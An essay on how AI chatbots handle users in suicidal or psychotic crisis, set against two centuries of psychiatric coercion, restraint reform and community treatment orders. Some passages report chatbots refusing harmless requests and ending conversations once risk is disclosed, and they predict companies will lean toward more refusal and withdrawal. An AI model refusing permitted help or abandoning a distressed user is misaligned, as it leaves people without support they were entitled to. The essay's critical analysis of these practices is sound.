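# Coercion and autonomy in AI crisis intervention: lessons from the history of psychiatry

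## What a chatbot does when a user is in crisis

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Their makers built them as general assistants, but many people confide in them, and some write about wanting to die or hurting themselves. Others show signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, or of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. The companies have responded with crisis interventions, which use software, rules and small teams of reviewers to handle conversations that suggest the user is in danger. These interventions range from a gentler answer to a message to the user's parents.

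Psychiatry has intervened in crises for about two centuries, often against the person's wishes. Doctors and courts have had the power to confine people and treat them by force for their own good, and patients, lawyers and clinicians have repeatedly fought to limit that power. The underlying problem remains much the same, because a person in danger may not want help and the helper may be wrong about the danger.

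### How many people this concerns

The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into both groups.

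ChatGPT has so many users that even a small percentage of them is a lot of people. Working from the same data, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. The service has since grown, and OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review from an arm of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. If the 0.15% rate has held, that would mean roughly 1.5 million people a week.

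OpenAI warned that these numbers could change materially as its methods improve. They count conversations that contain certain signs, not people who will come to harm. The company also acknowledged that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

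### The steps, from detection to emergency response

No company uses every step below, and a conversation can skip several of them. At each step, it matters who makes the decision and whether the user finds out.

Crisis intervention starts with automated detection. On Claude's consumer app, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. The scan is deliberately broad. Under Anthropic's published protocol, it also picks out fiction about suicide and questions from users who are worried about someone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and that can change ChatGPT's answers in a later, separate chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and restricts their use to serious safety concerns.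 In its own tests, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistaken note could still affect later chats. The announcement doesn't mention telling users that a note exists or letting them correct it. No employee makes a decision about the individual at this stage, though staff and their clinical advisers decided beforehand what the software should look for.

Next, the reply changes, mostly because of training. Both companies train their models to acknowledge distress and point the user toward human help, and ChatGPT may also suggest grounding exercises, which calm panic by turning attention to the user's surroundings. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also begun to route some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, because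 the company found that it applied safety guidelines more consistently. The switch is automatic, and OpenAI's October 2025 account of it does not mention telling the user. There is also no settled standard for a better answer. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to users in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A model may also refuse a request. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and additional software blocks replies that go against that training. The user can see that the model has refused but may not know why. More recent training aims for partial refusal, in which the model withholds the dangerous part of an answer and helps with the rest.

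Chatbots can err by refusing harmless requests or by answering dangerous ones. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, its models of the time refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on the subject and handled clearly dangerous single messages appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer conversations, the best of those models behaved appropriately in 86% of scenarios, with both refusing too much and revealing too much counted as failures. OpenAI has described a similar weakness in ChatGPT, whose safety training can degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that OpenAI meant to prevent.

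Showing a helpline is the most open of the steps. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the detection system, not Claude itself, triggers a banner with crisis lines and a tool for writing a safety plan. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. Using or ignoring it does not affect the user's account, and Anthropic passes nothing from the conversation to the helpline. ChatGPT puts the referral in its reply, naming the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. In both products the user decides whether to call, but the referral only works if the software displays it. After OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute reran its test prompts and judged that ChatGPT had missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made.

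Some chatbots withdraw, which here means that they end or close off a conversation because the user has disclosed risk. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the main AI companies' practices in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They reported that, as of February 2026, Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt looked very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. In their view, cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. Anthropic's protocol instead has Claude stay in the conversation.

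Withdrawal differs from restricting an account, which companies mostly do in response to other problems. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI bans users it finds planning violence and lets them appeal. Anthropic closes accounts once it confirms that the user is under 18. A suicidal sixteen-year-old who mentions their age to Claude could therefore lose access during the crisis for an unrelated reason.

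None of the steps so far requires a person to read the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. It has since extended review to self-harm for teenagers whose account a parent has linked to their own and for adults who have named a trusted contact for the company to notify. Reviewers decide whether the concern is serious, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour. Adults who have named a contact see a notice that OpenAI may notify that person, and OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that there will be no review without this notice. It makes no such promise in its account of how it reviews suspected violence. Anthropic has internal procedures for cases in which someone else reports a concern about a user, but its protocol does not specify what those procedures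 can lead to.

If the reviewers are worried enough, the company may send an outside alert, a message to a third person about the user. Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's get an email, text or phone notification with only the information they need to help keep the teen safe, and they cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager can undo the link at any time, which also ends the alerts.

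The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent alert came. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings. The institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Its results fit that inference, but outside testers cannot tell whether the software missed a message or a reviewer read it and decided against an alert. If the inference is right, the system works least well for teenagers disclosing for the first time.

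The last step is an emergency response. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's stated reason for calling the police is imminent danger to other people, although the security firm Bitdefender has reported that OpenAI may also call them about a teenager in danger whose parents it cannot reach. Even if the company never calls the police, a conversation can lead to a police visit requested by someone who never saw it. Helpline staff sometimes call the police when they judge that a caller is about to act, and in its sample alert, OpenAI advises the trusted contact to call emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety.

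### What psychiatry can do to a person

Officers who take a person to hospital hand them over to clinicians, who have powers that no software company has. Involuntary commitment means legally detaining a person in a psychiatric hospital without their consent. In the United States, it usually begins with an emergency hold, often of up to 72 hours, and a longer stay generally needs a court's approval.

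Inside the hospital, staff may use restraint (holding a person or using straps to limit their movement), seclusion (shutting them alone in a room they cannot leave) or forced medication (giving them a psychiatric drug they refuse, by injection if necessary). In many places, except in an emergency, the hospital needs a legal decision separate from the detention before it can medicate a patient who objects.

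Much depends on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis does not by itself remove capacity. A person with schizophrenia may be able to decide about an operation, and someone with no psychiatric history may lose capacity for a few hours through drink or exhaustion. Capacity is also separate from danger, since a person at high risk can still understand exactly what they are refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems that check for signs of danger, but neither company describes any attempt to judge capacity.

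American law gives the state two grounds for overriding a person in these ways. One is *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the authority to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The other is the police power, a general authority to protect the public that extends far beyond policing. A man who threatens his neighbours falls under the police power, while a woman who has stopped eating because she believes her food is poisoned falls under *parens patriae*. A person at risk of suicide also falls mainly under *parens patriae*.

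OpenAI's rules also distinguish between danger to others and danger to oneself. If a user threatens others, OpenAI may ban the account and inform the police. If an adult user endangers only themselves, it offers resources and alerts a contact if the user has chosen one, but does not inform the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that this was because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

### Doing too much and doing too little

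A chatbot cannot physically confine a user, but the company that runs it can monitor what people write, withhold answers, abandon a conversation, and summon people who have the power to detain the user. The question is how far these acts resemble those that psychiatry spent two centuries learning to limit, and whether the limits that worked in psychiatry would work for chatbots. The comparison is imperfect because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, clinicians accept a duty of care and enforceable legal boundaries on when and how they act, while AI companies have accepted nothing equivalent, though families have begun asking courts to hold the companies responsible.

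A chatbot can fail users by overriding them too readily. If someone was venting, or the worst of their crisis has passed, an intervention may alarm a relative or bring the police to their door. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Many people also keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation, so intervening with one person can discourage others from disclosing theirs.

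A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and do too little for someone who is about to die. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend. She died by suicide before OpenAI offered any way to alert someone outside the conversation. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they put it down to the job hunt.

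## How psychiatric coercion was reformed and what replaced it

On a sceptical reading of psychiatric history, coercion never really declines. When reformers ban one tool, staff turn to another, moving from chains to straitjackets, then to locked rooms, then to injections. If that is right, anyone who hopes to make crisis intervention less coercive should expect the same kind of substitution.

It is hard to prove that one coercive tool replaced another. Doing so requires evidence that the second spread because the first had gone, and hospitals have rarely counted everything they did to patients. It also matters whether the new tool was as bad as the old one.

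### From chains to locked rooms

According to legend, the physician Philippe Pinel freed the inmates of the Bicêtre hospital in Paris from their chains in 1793. Historians now give much of the credit for the real events to Jean-Baptiste Pussin, the hospital's lay superintendent. *Hamilton Labbat on the Use and Abuse of Restraint*, a book review from 1849, retells the legend. In its version, Pinel began with twelve men and first had twelve strong waistcoats made, with long sleeves that staff could tie behind the back. One of the men, an English captain, had spent forty years in chains, and Pinel freed him on condition that he put on a waistcoat. Even in this admiring account, straitjackets replaced the chains, although the captain could now walk about all day.

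In the same decade William Tuke, a Quaker merchant, founded the Retreat near York. He and Pinel became known for "moral treatment", which tried to change patients' behaviour through kindness and firmness, with as little physical restraint as possible. Patients were still not free to leave. The asylums that followed held all their patients involuntarily, and voluntary admission began only around 1930 (Whittington, Aluh and Caldas-de-Almeida, 2023, *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?*). The French philosopher Michel Foucault later argued that Tuke had merely replaced chains with guilt and constant observation. Patients might well have preferred the guilt to the chains, and historians dispute how fair Foucault's criticism was to the Retreat.

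In June 1838 Robert Gardiner Hill, house surgeon at the small Lincoln asylum, announced in a lecture that he had not used mechanical restraint for sixteen months, meaning devices that confine the limbs, such as straitjackets, straps, hobbles and restraint chairs. John Conolly soon adopted this "non-restraint" system at Hanwell, a much larger asylum west of London. Neither man gave up seclusion at first, and Conolly openly recommended it as a substitute for restraint. Topp (2018), in *Single Rooms, Seclusion and the Non-Restraint Movement in British Asylums, 1838–1844*, found that asylums had long secluded violent patients, but that those adopting non-restraint commonly used seclusion more.

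Hill's opponents cited the case of a Lincoln patient known as Miss A. Staff had previously strapped her down during violent episodes. Under the new system they locked her in a small room for days on end and bolted her chamber pot to the floor because she threw it. William Cookson, a physician at the asylum, wrote to *The Lancet* that the end of visible restraint had brought "much secret oppression, much hidden violence". Cookson was not neutral, since he defended restraint, and Hill replied that Cookson's ally Samuel Hadwen had secluded patients freely when he ran the wards.

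The Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy, government inspectors with less of a stake in the argument, visited Hanwell in 1843. They found nobody in mechanical restraint, but they watched four or five nurses force a struggling woman into a cell. They concluded that manual force and seclusion were "only particular modes of restraint", to be judged by their results. They also worried that seclusion was easier to abuse because it was harder to see. In 1845 Parliament required asylums to keep a register of seclusion as well as restraint.

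Conolly defended seclusion on the grounds that a short spell in a quiet room protected an agitated patient from the noise and provocation of the ward. He conceded that it could do as much harm as straps if attendants used it as a punishment or neglected the secluded patient. His remedies were strict instructions to attendants, padded rooms, and covered holes in the doors so that staff could look in. Humanitarian reform made padded cells and inspection holes standard in asylums.

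The Lincoln asylum went further and gave up seclusion as a means of control, soon after Hill's successor, William Smith, stopped secluding Miss A in 1841. In 1844 the Commissioners knew of no other asylum that had done this. Smith wrote that attendants had come to rely on the locked door instead of paying attention to difficult patients, so he had to watch the attendants more closely. He also accepted that a patient would occasionally hit someone. By his account, Miss A was soon running errands in town with her attendant and going to the asylum's dances. Smith was judging his own experiment, in a small asylum with mostly middle-class patients, but it is evidence that a hospital can give up seclusion as well as restraint if it will pay for the staff and tolerate some risk.

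### Drugs, critics and former patients

Asylum doctors had used sedatives since the nineteenth century, but the big change came with chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, in the early 1950s. It reduced hallucinations and delusions in many patients and also made them quieter. Bornemann, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Reform of care for people with mental illness in two German states*, interviewed twenty people about psychiatry in East and West Germany between 1960 and 1985, many of them former staff. The interviewees welcomed the new drugs as a way to handle agitation without physical force. One recalled that the use of force depended a lot on who was on duty, since one carer would use it where another would persuade the patient with "the tongues of angels".

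The researchers interviewed no former patients, and some former patients elsewhere called the same drugs a chemical straitjacket. Both descriptions can be true, because an injection, unlike a strap, may treat psychosis while also subduing the person. A fall in the use of straps is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a ward has become less coercive.

In 1961, the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Asylums* was one of two American books that attacked the psychiatric hospital itself. After a year of fieldwork at St Elizabeths, a huge public hospital in Washington, Goffman described it as a "total institution", a place that controls every part of its inmates' lives, as a prison or barracks does. Staff took away patients' clothes, privacy and daily choices, then treated their protests or withdrawal as symptoms. Critics objected that Goffman had generalised from one hospital and gave few measurements,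 and he admitted that his account was partisan. The British researchers John Wing and George Brown later compared three hospitals and found that he was partly right. Patients on barren wards were more withdrawn, and some improved when conditions on the ward improved. But serious illness remained, and a barren life outside hospital could do similar damage.

Thomas Szasz, himself a psychiatrist, made a more radical argument in *The Myth of Mental Illness*. He held that disease means damage or malfunction in the body, so what psychiatrists call mental illness is really "problems in living". He concluded that locking someone up for it is punishment without a crime. Szasz accepted psychiatry between consenting adults but opposed all involuntary commitment. Other psychiatrists answered that medicine has always recognised diseases from symptoms and suffering before finding a physical cause, as it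 did with epilepsy and migraine. Szasz's argument does little to answer a second reply, that a person may lack the capacity to make a decision whether or not their condition is called an illness.

In the early 1970s, former patients began to organise for themselves. *Changing Psychiatry or Changing Society?* (Kritsotaki, 2021) describes a movement that borrowed sit-ins and demonstrations from other protest movements of the time. Its members wanted the right to refuse treatment and an end to involuntary hospitalisation and forced treatment, especially psychosurgery and electroconvulsive therapy. They published magazines such as *Madness Network News*, ran drop-in centres, and held a yearly conference in the United States on human rights and psychiatric oppression.

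The movement's best-known book is Judi Chamberlin's *On Our Own* (1978). Chamberlin became depressed after a miscarriage in 1966, and doctors later committed her to a state hospital against her will. She found better help at a crisis house in Vancouver where the staff did not act as medical authorities and nobody could be held. She argued that people in distress need a place to go where they cannot be confined, and that former patients should run it. Such services have less to offer someone who wants no help, but Chamberlin thought force was wrong even then.

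The movement split in the 1980s. "Consumer" groups accepted medical treatment as one choice among several, worked with professionals and took government money. Those who called themselves survivors of psychiatry kept the original demands and thought the consumers had been bought off. Kritsotaki notes that health systems had by then met some of the early demands about involuntary treatment and patients' rights, which helps explain why the more moderate consumer wing grew.

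### Closing the asylums

American state hospitals held about 560,000 patients in 1955 and roughly a quarter as many in 1980. Drugs, cost-cutting, scandals and court rulings all contributed to the decline. It was the largest reduction in psychiatric confinement in history by number of patients. It is also the strongest evidence that reform can achieve something, because hundreds of thousands of people avoided the years or decades they would once have spent in an institution.

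The replacement services often failed to appear. Kritsotaki notes that former patients faced stigma, poverty and homelessness, which critics of the closures regard as a harm in its own right. In 1973 the Wisconsin psychiatrist Darold Treffert wrote of patients "dying with their rights on", meaning people whose liberty the law had protected so carefully that nobody intervened before they died. Such cases show that a fall in coercion is not proof of success, because a service can achieve it by turning people away. They do not prove that the old hospitals were better, since patients died there too.

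Italy is the usual example of a closure that worked. The psychiatrist Franco Basaglia, who had opened up the asylums he ran at Gorizia and Trieste, led the campaign for a 1978 law that closed the mental hospitals and moved care to community services and small wards in general hospitals. The law still allowed compulsory treatment for short, renewable periods. According to Whittington and colleagues, involuntary admissions fell over the following eighteen years. In England, they rose between 1988 and 2008 as the number of beds fell. Whittington and colleagues suggest that Italy did better because it expanded community care at the same time and had a new legal framework and a national movement supporting the change. That is plausible, but comparisons of whole countries cannot rule out other causes. Italy's community services were also uneven, and where they came late, families provided much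 of the care.

### Compulsion outside hospital

Closing the asylums created a new worry about "revolving-door" patients, who recovered in hospital, stopped their medication after discharge and came back. More than seventy jurisdictions have responded with some version of the community treatment order (CTO), which places legal conditions on a patient living at home. England and Wales introduced theirs in 2008. A CTO there lasts up to six months at first and can require the patient to take medication, keep appointments or live at a certain address. Nobody may inject the patient by force at home, but the psychiatrist can recall them to hospital for up to 72 hours.

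Supporters hoped that this lighter form of compulsion would replace a heavier one. Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, tested this in a randomised trial of 336 patients with psychosis who were in hospital involuntarily and whose clinicians thought them suitable for supervision after discharge. Half were assigned to leave on a CTO and the rest on Section 17 leave, an older arrangement that lets a detained patient out for a short trial period while still subject to recall. Both groups were meant to get the same amount of clinical contact, and by the patients' own reports they did. The main outcome was whether a patient was readmitted to a psychiatric hospital within twelve months.

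The first period of compulsory supervision lasted a median of 183 days in the community treatment order (CTO) group and 8 days in the other group. The longer supervision made no difference to readmission, which was 36% in both groups (59 of 166 patients and 60 of 167). Symptoms and social functioning did not differ either. Over the year, CTO patients spent a median of 255 days under some form of compulsion, compared with 102 for the others. For these patients, the new power added to hospital treatment rather than replacing it.

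Tom Burns, who led the trial, had supported CTOs for about twenty years. He told reporters that "the evidence is staring us in the face that CTOs don't work", as quoted in the National Elf Service's *Community treatment orders fail to reduce psychiatric readmissions for people with psychosis*. In *Community treatment orders*, Burns and Molodynski (2014) went on to call for a halt to new orders outside research. They also described psychiatrists who refused to enter more patients into the trial because they had seen with their own eyes that CTOs worked. They pointed out that nobody can see a change in the odds of relapse by watching individual patients.

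The trial has weaknesses. More than a fifth of the patients did not get what they were assigned, including 40 in the comparison group who went straight onto a CTO. Excluding those patients did not change the main result, though hospital stays were then shorter with a CTO. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a large drop in readmissions, from 48% to 32%, so it could have missed a small one. *Effect of increased compulsion on readmission to hospital* (Burns, Yeeles and colleagues, 2015) reports that 61% of the CTO group had returned to hospital within three years, against 68% of the comparison group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also understate a modest benefit, because by then 71 of the 165 comparison patients had been on a CTO too.

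Other psychiatrists criticised the trial's design. *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders* (Curtis, 2014) argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably did not use the powers assertively. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) gives some evidence against the second claim, because it found that psychiatrists had recalled 40% of 198 patients. The Treatment Advocacy Center (2021), an American group that campaigns for court-ordered outpatient treatment, objected that OCTET had compared two kinds of compulsion, neither of them like the American kind. The Center is right that the trial did not compare compulsion with purely voluntary care, but the two earlier randomised trials were both American, and neither found fewer readmissions in its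 main comparison.

CTOs may still help in ways that readmission figures don't measure. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs*, a commentary on the trial, cites non-randomised research in which they may have shortened hospital stays for some patients and reduced deaths from preventable physical illness. But doctors tend to renew the orders of patients who are doing well, which can make long orders look effective in non-randomised studies.

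The trial did not end the use of community treatment orders (CTOs). A parliamentary committee recommended abolishing them for patients detained under civil law, partly because psychiatrists use them disproportionately for Black and other ethnic minority patients. The government tightened the rules instead. Under the Mental Health Act 2025, the psychiatrist must show that serious harm may follow without treatment. The clinician who will look after the patient in the community must also agree in writing (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). The lawyers Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson do not expect the changes to start before 2028 (*Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, 2026).

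The law firm Mills & Reeve cites figures from England's care regulator showing that community treatment orders (CTOs) rose 17% between 2023/24 and 2024/25. Hospital detentions have not fallen to offset this rise. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26* recorded 56,461 new detentions in England, up 7.1% in a year, though incomplete returns make the trend uncertain.

### Where coercion fell and where it moved

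The best modern tests of the substitution claim come from countries that set out to reduce one particular tool. Dutch hospitals traditionally preferred seclusion to forced injections, which they considered too invasive. From 2006 to 2009 the government paid them €5 million a year to cut seclusion by 10% annually. *The effects of a nationwide program to reduce seclusion in the Netherlands* (Vruwink, Mulder and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of seclusions, which had been rising by 3.2% a year, began to fall by 2.0% a year.

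The figures on forced medication are harder to interpret. The total grew by 8.5% a year before the programme and by 8.0% a year during it, so the programme does not appear to have led staff to replace seclusion with drugs. Per involuntary admission, however, annual growth rose from 1.8% to 5.1%. Vruwink and colleagues thought staff might have made that substitution, but also noted that hospitals had begun to keep better records and that a 2008 law had made forced treatment easier.

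Later figures suggest that any shift from seclusion to forced injections was partial. *The Use of Coercive Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Steinert, Noorthoorn and Mulder, 2014) reports that the share of admitted Dutch patients who experienced any coercive measure fell from 13.2% in 2008 to 9% in 2012, while seclusion fell from 11.2% to 6.5%. If injections had fully replaced seclusion, the overall share would not have fallen. Some of the drop may be due to the register growing from eight hospitals to 53 over those years, because the hospitals that joined may already have used less coercion.

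In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the laws on forced medication, and doctors could use it only in emergencies until new laws passed in 2013. As Steinert and colleagues describe it, some patients then spent weeks or months detained but untreated, and there is evidence that staff secluded or restrained some of them more. But psychiatrists also found that they could persuade most patients to accept treatment, and they rarely asked the courts for permission to use force even after the law changed. This suggests that much of the earlier force had been unnecessary, although for some patients the ban seems to have replaced one form of coercion with another.

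Whether replacing one coercive measure with another is an improvement can depend on the patient. Steinert and colleagues cite studies in which almost half of patients would choose medication if coercion became unavoidable, and the other half would choose seclusion.

Denmark comes closest to the pattern that sceptics describe. In 2014 it set out to halve the use of belts to strap patients to beds. Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, found that the country had missed the target and that the overall use of force had increased. *Coercion at Psychiatric Institutions* (2021), a briefing by the Danish campaign groups DIGNITY and Better Psychiatry, reports that staff in some regions had replaced belts with methods such as sedating drugs. A new plan from 2025 limits belts to exceptional cases and to four hours. DIGNITY's *The Use of Belt Fixation* (2026) points out that the plan also introduces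 "less intrusive" measures, including locking patients in their rooms. Conolly similarly replaced mechanical restraints with seclusion at Hanwell.

Some hospitals also used one form of coercion less without using others more. At a Danish university hospital studied in *Do improved structural surroundings reduce restrictive practices in psychiatry?*, belt restraint and forced emergency medication both fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019, while staff held patients down by hand about as often as before. *Can “Model Projects of Need-Adapted Care” Reduce Involuntary Hospital Treatment* followed 193 acute-ward patients in German projects that tried to fit care to individual needs. The number restrained fell from 15 to 6, and the number secluded did not rise.

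In a third case, a real decline in restraint could easily be mistaken for a switch to forced medication. *Aims to Reduce Coercive Measures in Forensic Inpatient Treatment* describes a forensic service where forced medication overtook restraint after a new policy in 2011, mostly because restraint had dropped. The number of patients forcibly medicated was 12 in 2011 and 11 in 2018, with a peak of 16 in between.

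Legal rules have had mixed results. Since 2018, a judge in Germany has had to come to the bedside if staff want to keep a patient strapped down for more than half an hour, and a staff member must stay with the patient throughout. *Estimating costs of bedside assessment by a judge* reports that the share of patients subjected to freedom-restricting coercion in the state of Baden-Württemberg fell from 6.6% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2019. That category covers restraint and seclusion, so it would not show a shift to forced medication. Finland changed its laws several times over fifteen years without reducing the risk of seclusion or restraint. Vruwink and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of any national training or guidelines. They contrast Finland with Pennsylvania, whose state hospitals nearly eliminated both practices through new policy and sustained leadership.

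Substitution is therefore common but not inevitable. One form of coercion tends to replace another when a reform restricts a single method and leaves staff as short of time and as frightened of violence as before. The most convincing reductions in coercion came where hospitals gave staff alternatives and managers kept pressing for change. This is an interpretation of scattered cases and has not been tested, and differences between patients may also matter. In *Reduction of coercive measures under routine conditions in psychiatric hospitals 2004–2019*, Steinert, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) found large reductions in German old-age psychiatry and much smaller ones on general wards.

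### What this predicts for chatbots

AI companies may come under pressure to start sending the police to suicidal users, as crisis lines sometimes do. If a legislature or a company itself ruled this out, the company would still fear that a user might die and that it would be blamed. It could still make its model refuse more, end conversations sooner, scan more messages, keep longer notes on users or close the accounts of people who seem risky. Psychiatry's experience gives reason to expect some shift toward such measures, although the argument rests on analogy.

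The movement could be faster than it was in hospitals. It took four or five nurses to force one woman into a cell at Hanwell, while a company can change how its chatbot responds to millions of people with one update. It would also be harder to see, because a police visit has witnesses and often leaves a record, while a user whose chat closes after a mention of suicide may tell nobody. If fewer users mention suicide, outsiders cannot tell whether fewer are in crisis or fewer are willing to say so.

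Some of these substitutions would be improvements, since an unnecessary refusal is much less harmful than a police visit to a user who was only venting. But ending the conversation may be worse than a police visit for someone close to suicide who has confided in nobody else. It would leave that person in a similar position to patients whose hospitals closed before anything had opened to replace them.

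The remedy of 1845 would be easier to apply to software than it was to asylums, because companies already log much of what their systems do. A company that stopped dispatching police could publish how often, before and after the change, it refused, withdrew, sent a conversation to human review, alerted someone or closed an account. If those numbers stayed level and users in danger still reached help, the prediction would be wrong.

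## What counts as coercion, and which chatbot behaviours qualify

Even if a company published every refusal, alert and closed chat, it and its critics could still disagree about which were coercive, because the word is partly an accusation. *Coercion and Mental Health Treatment* (Winick, 1997) points out that judges use it to condemn conduct they find objectionable, and that courts must rule that conduct either was or wasn't coercive, even though pressure comes in degrees. Psychiatrists and philosophers have tried to describe those degrees, and their distinctions apply fairly well to chatbots.

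### Five kinds of pressure

In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked "treatment pressures", the ways of moving a reluctant person toward care. Suppose a patient does not want to take a drug. The mildest pressure is persuasion, in which the psychiatrist gives reasons, such as what happened the last time the patient stopped. The next is interpersonal leverage, in which the psychiatrist uses the relationship by saying how disappointed she would be. This works only if the patient cares what she thinks.

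An inducement offers patients something they would not otherwise get, such as a gift voucher for each injection, while a threat is a warning that they will lose something they should have, such as help with housing. Compulsion is the strongest form of pressure, because staff give the injection even if the patient refuses.

The four lower steps work through the patient's own choice. Szmukler and Appelbaum thought that, of these, only some threats counted as coercion, and that clinicians need a stronger justification for each higher step. Later writers call compulsion "formal coercion" because the law usually regulates it. They use "informal coercion" for pressure that coerces without a legal order, which is mostly unregulated.

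The ranking covers the kind of pressure but not the amount. Some staff interviewed for *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion*, a study in child and adolescent psychiatry, described repeating their persuasion over time to wear down a patient's resistance. *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* (Pelto-Piri et al., 2019) proposed adding three kinds of influence to the ranking: cheating, a disciplinary style, and appeals to rules and routines. A chatbot that tells a user its guidelines require a helpline call is appealing to rules.

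### The moral baseline

Szmukler and Appelbaum took their test for a threat from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they have a right to be, and an offer if it would not. Wertheimer called the position the person has a right to the moral baseline, and it depends on how whoever makes the proposal ought to treat them.

Hempeler and colleagues (2024), in *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, illustrate the test with a professional who tells a patient that she cannot leave the hospital unless she takes her medication. This is a threat if she came in voluntarily and has a right to leave. If a court has detained her for six weeks and the hospital is proposing early leave on condition that she takes the medication, the same statement is an offer, because she loses nothing she was entitled to if she refuses.

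Wertheimer added that a threat coerces only when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative, as "Your money or your life" does. A thief who threatens to take a cashier's sandwich unless she empties the till wrongs her, but he does not coerce her into handing over the money, because she could reasonably give up the sandwich instead.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot is coercing a user because nobody has settled what users are entitled to. A chatbot might say it will keep talking only if the user calls a helpline. This is an offer if the company owes users nothing beyond its terms of service, but a threat if someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts has a right not to be cut off. Families raise a similar problem because a relative's duties, unlike a psychiatrist's, are mostly unwritten. *Strategies to promote treatment compliance*, a study of relatives of people with serious mental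 illness, found that inducements and threats are harder to tell apart when they come from relatives than when they come from professionals.

One modest baseline is that users should not lose anything by being honest. Someone who admits to wanting to die should not, for that reason, lose access to a chatbot they would have kept by hiding it. On this view, refusing to continue until the user makes a call is a threat. Withholding dangerous information is not, because the user had no right to it before the disclosure either. A company could answer that it cannot conduct some conversations safely and that nobody is entitled to an unsafe service. That would be fair if the company had evidence that stopping the conversation was safer.

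### When an offer is coercive anyway

Hempeler and colleagues object that Wertheimer's test depends too much on what the speaker says and too little on the speaker's power. They borrow a case from the philosopher Michael Rhodes, in which a notorious mobster asks a grocer to sell him apples below the market price. The mobster means no harm and makes no threat. The grocer sells because he fears what will happen if he refuses, and most people would say he had little choice.

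Their psychiatric example is Alex, who has schizophrenia and has come to a hospital but wants to go home. The psychiatrist knows she has no legal grounds to hold him and tells him she thinks he should stay. In one version, Alex hears this in an ordinary consulting room with a friendly nurse beside him, thinks it over and agrees. In the other, a security guard sits outside the door, and the room has a bench in the corner like the one staff once strapped him to. He agrees because he expects to be strapped down again if he refuses. The psychiatrist says the same thing both times, so both versions count as persuasion in the ranking of pressures.

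A second patient, Mika, skips group therapy. If a peer support worker tells her he would be disappointed, she can accept that. The same words may frighten her into going if they come from the psychiatrist whose upcoming report will decide whether she gets a place in assisted living.

From these cases Hempeler and colleagues build a definition. One person informally coerces another into doing something when four conditions hold:

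1. The first person proposes it.
2. The second believes that refusing will leave them worse off than they are entitled to be.
3. The circumstances justify that belief, even if it is false.
4. Given the belief, it is understandable that they see no reasonable alternative.

Under the third condition, a patient can feel coerced without being coerced. For example, the psychiatrist would not have coerced Alex if he had stayed because of a delusion that she would signal strangers to attack him.

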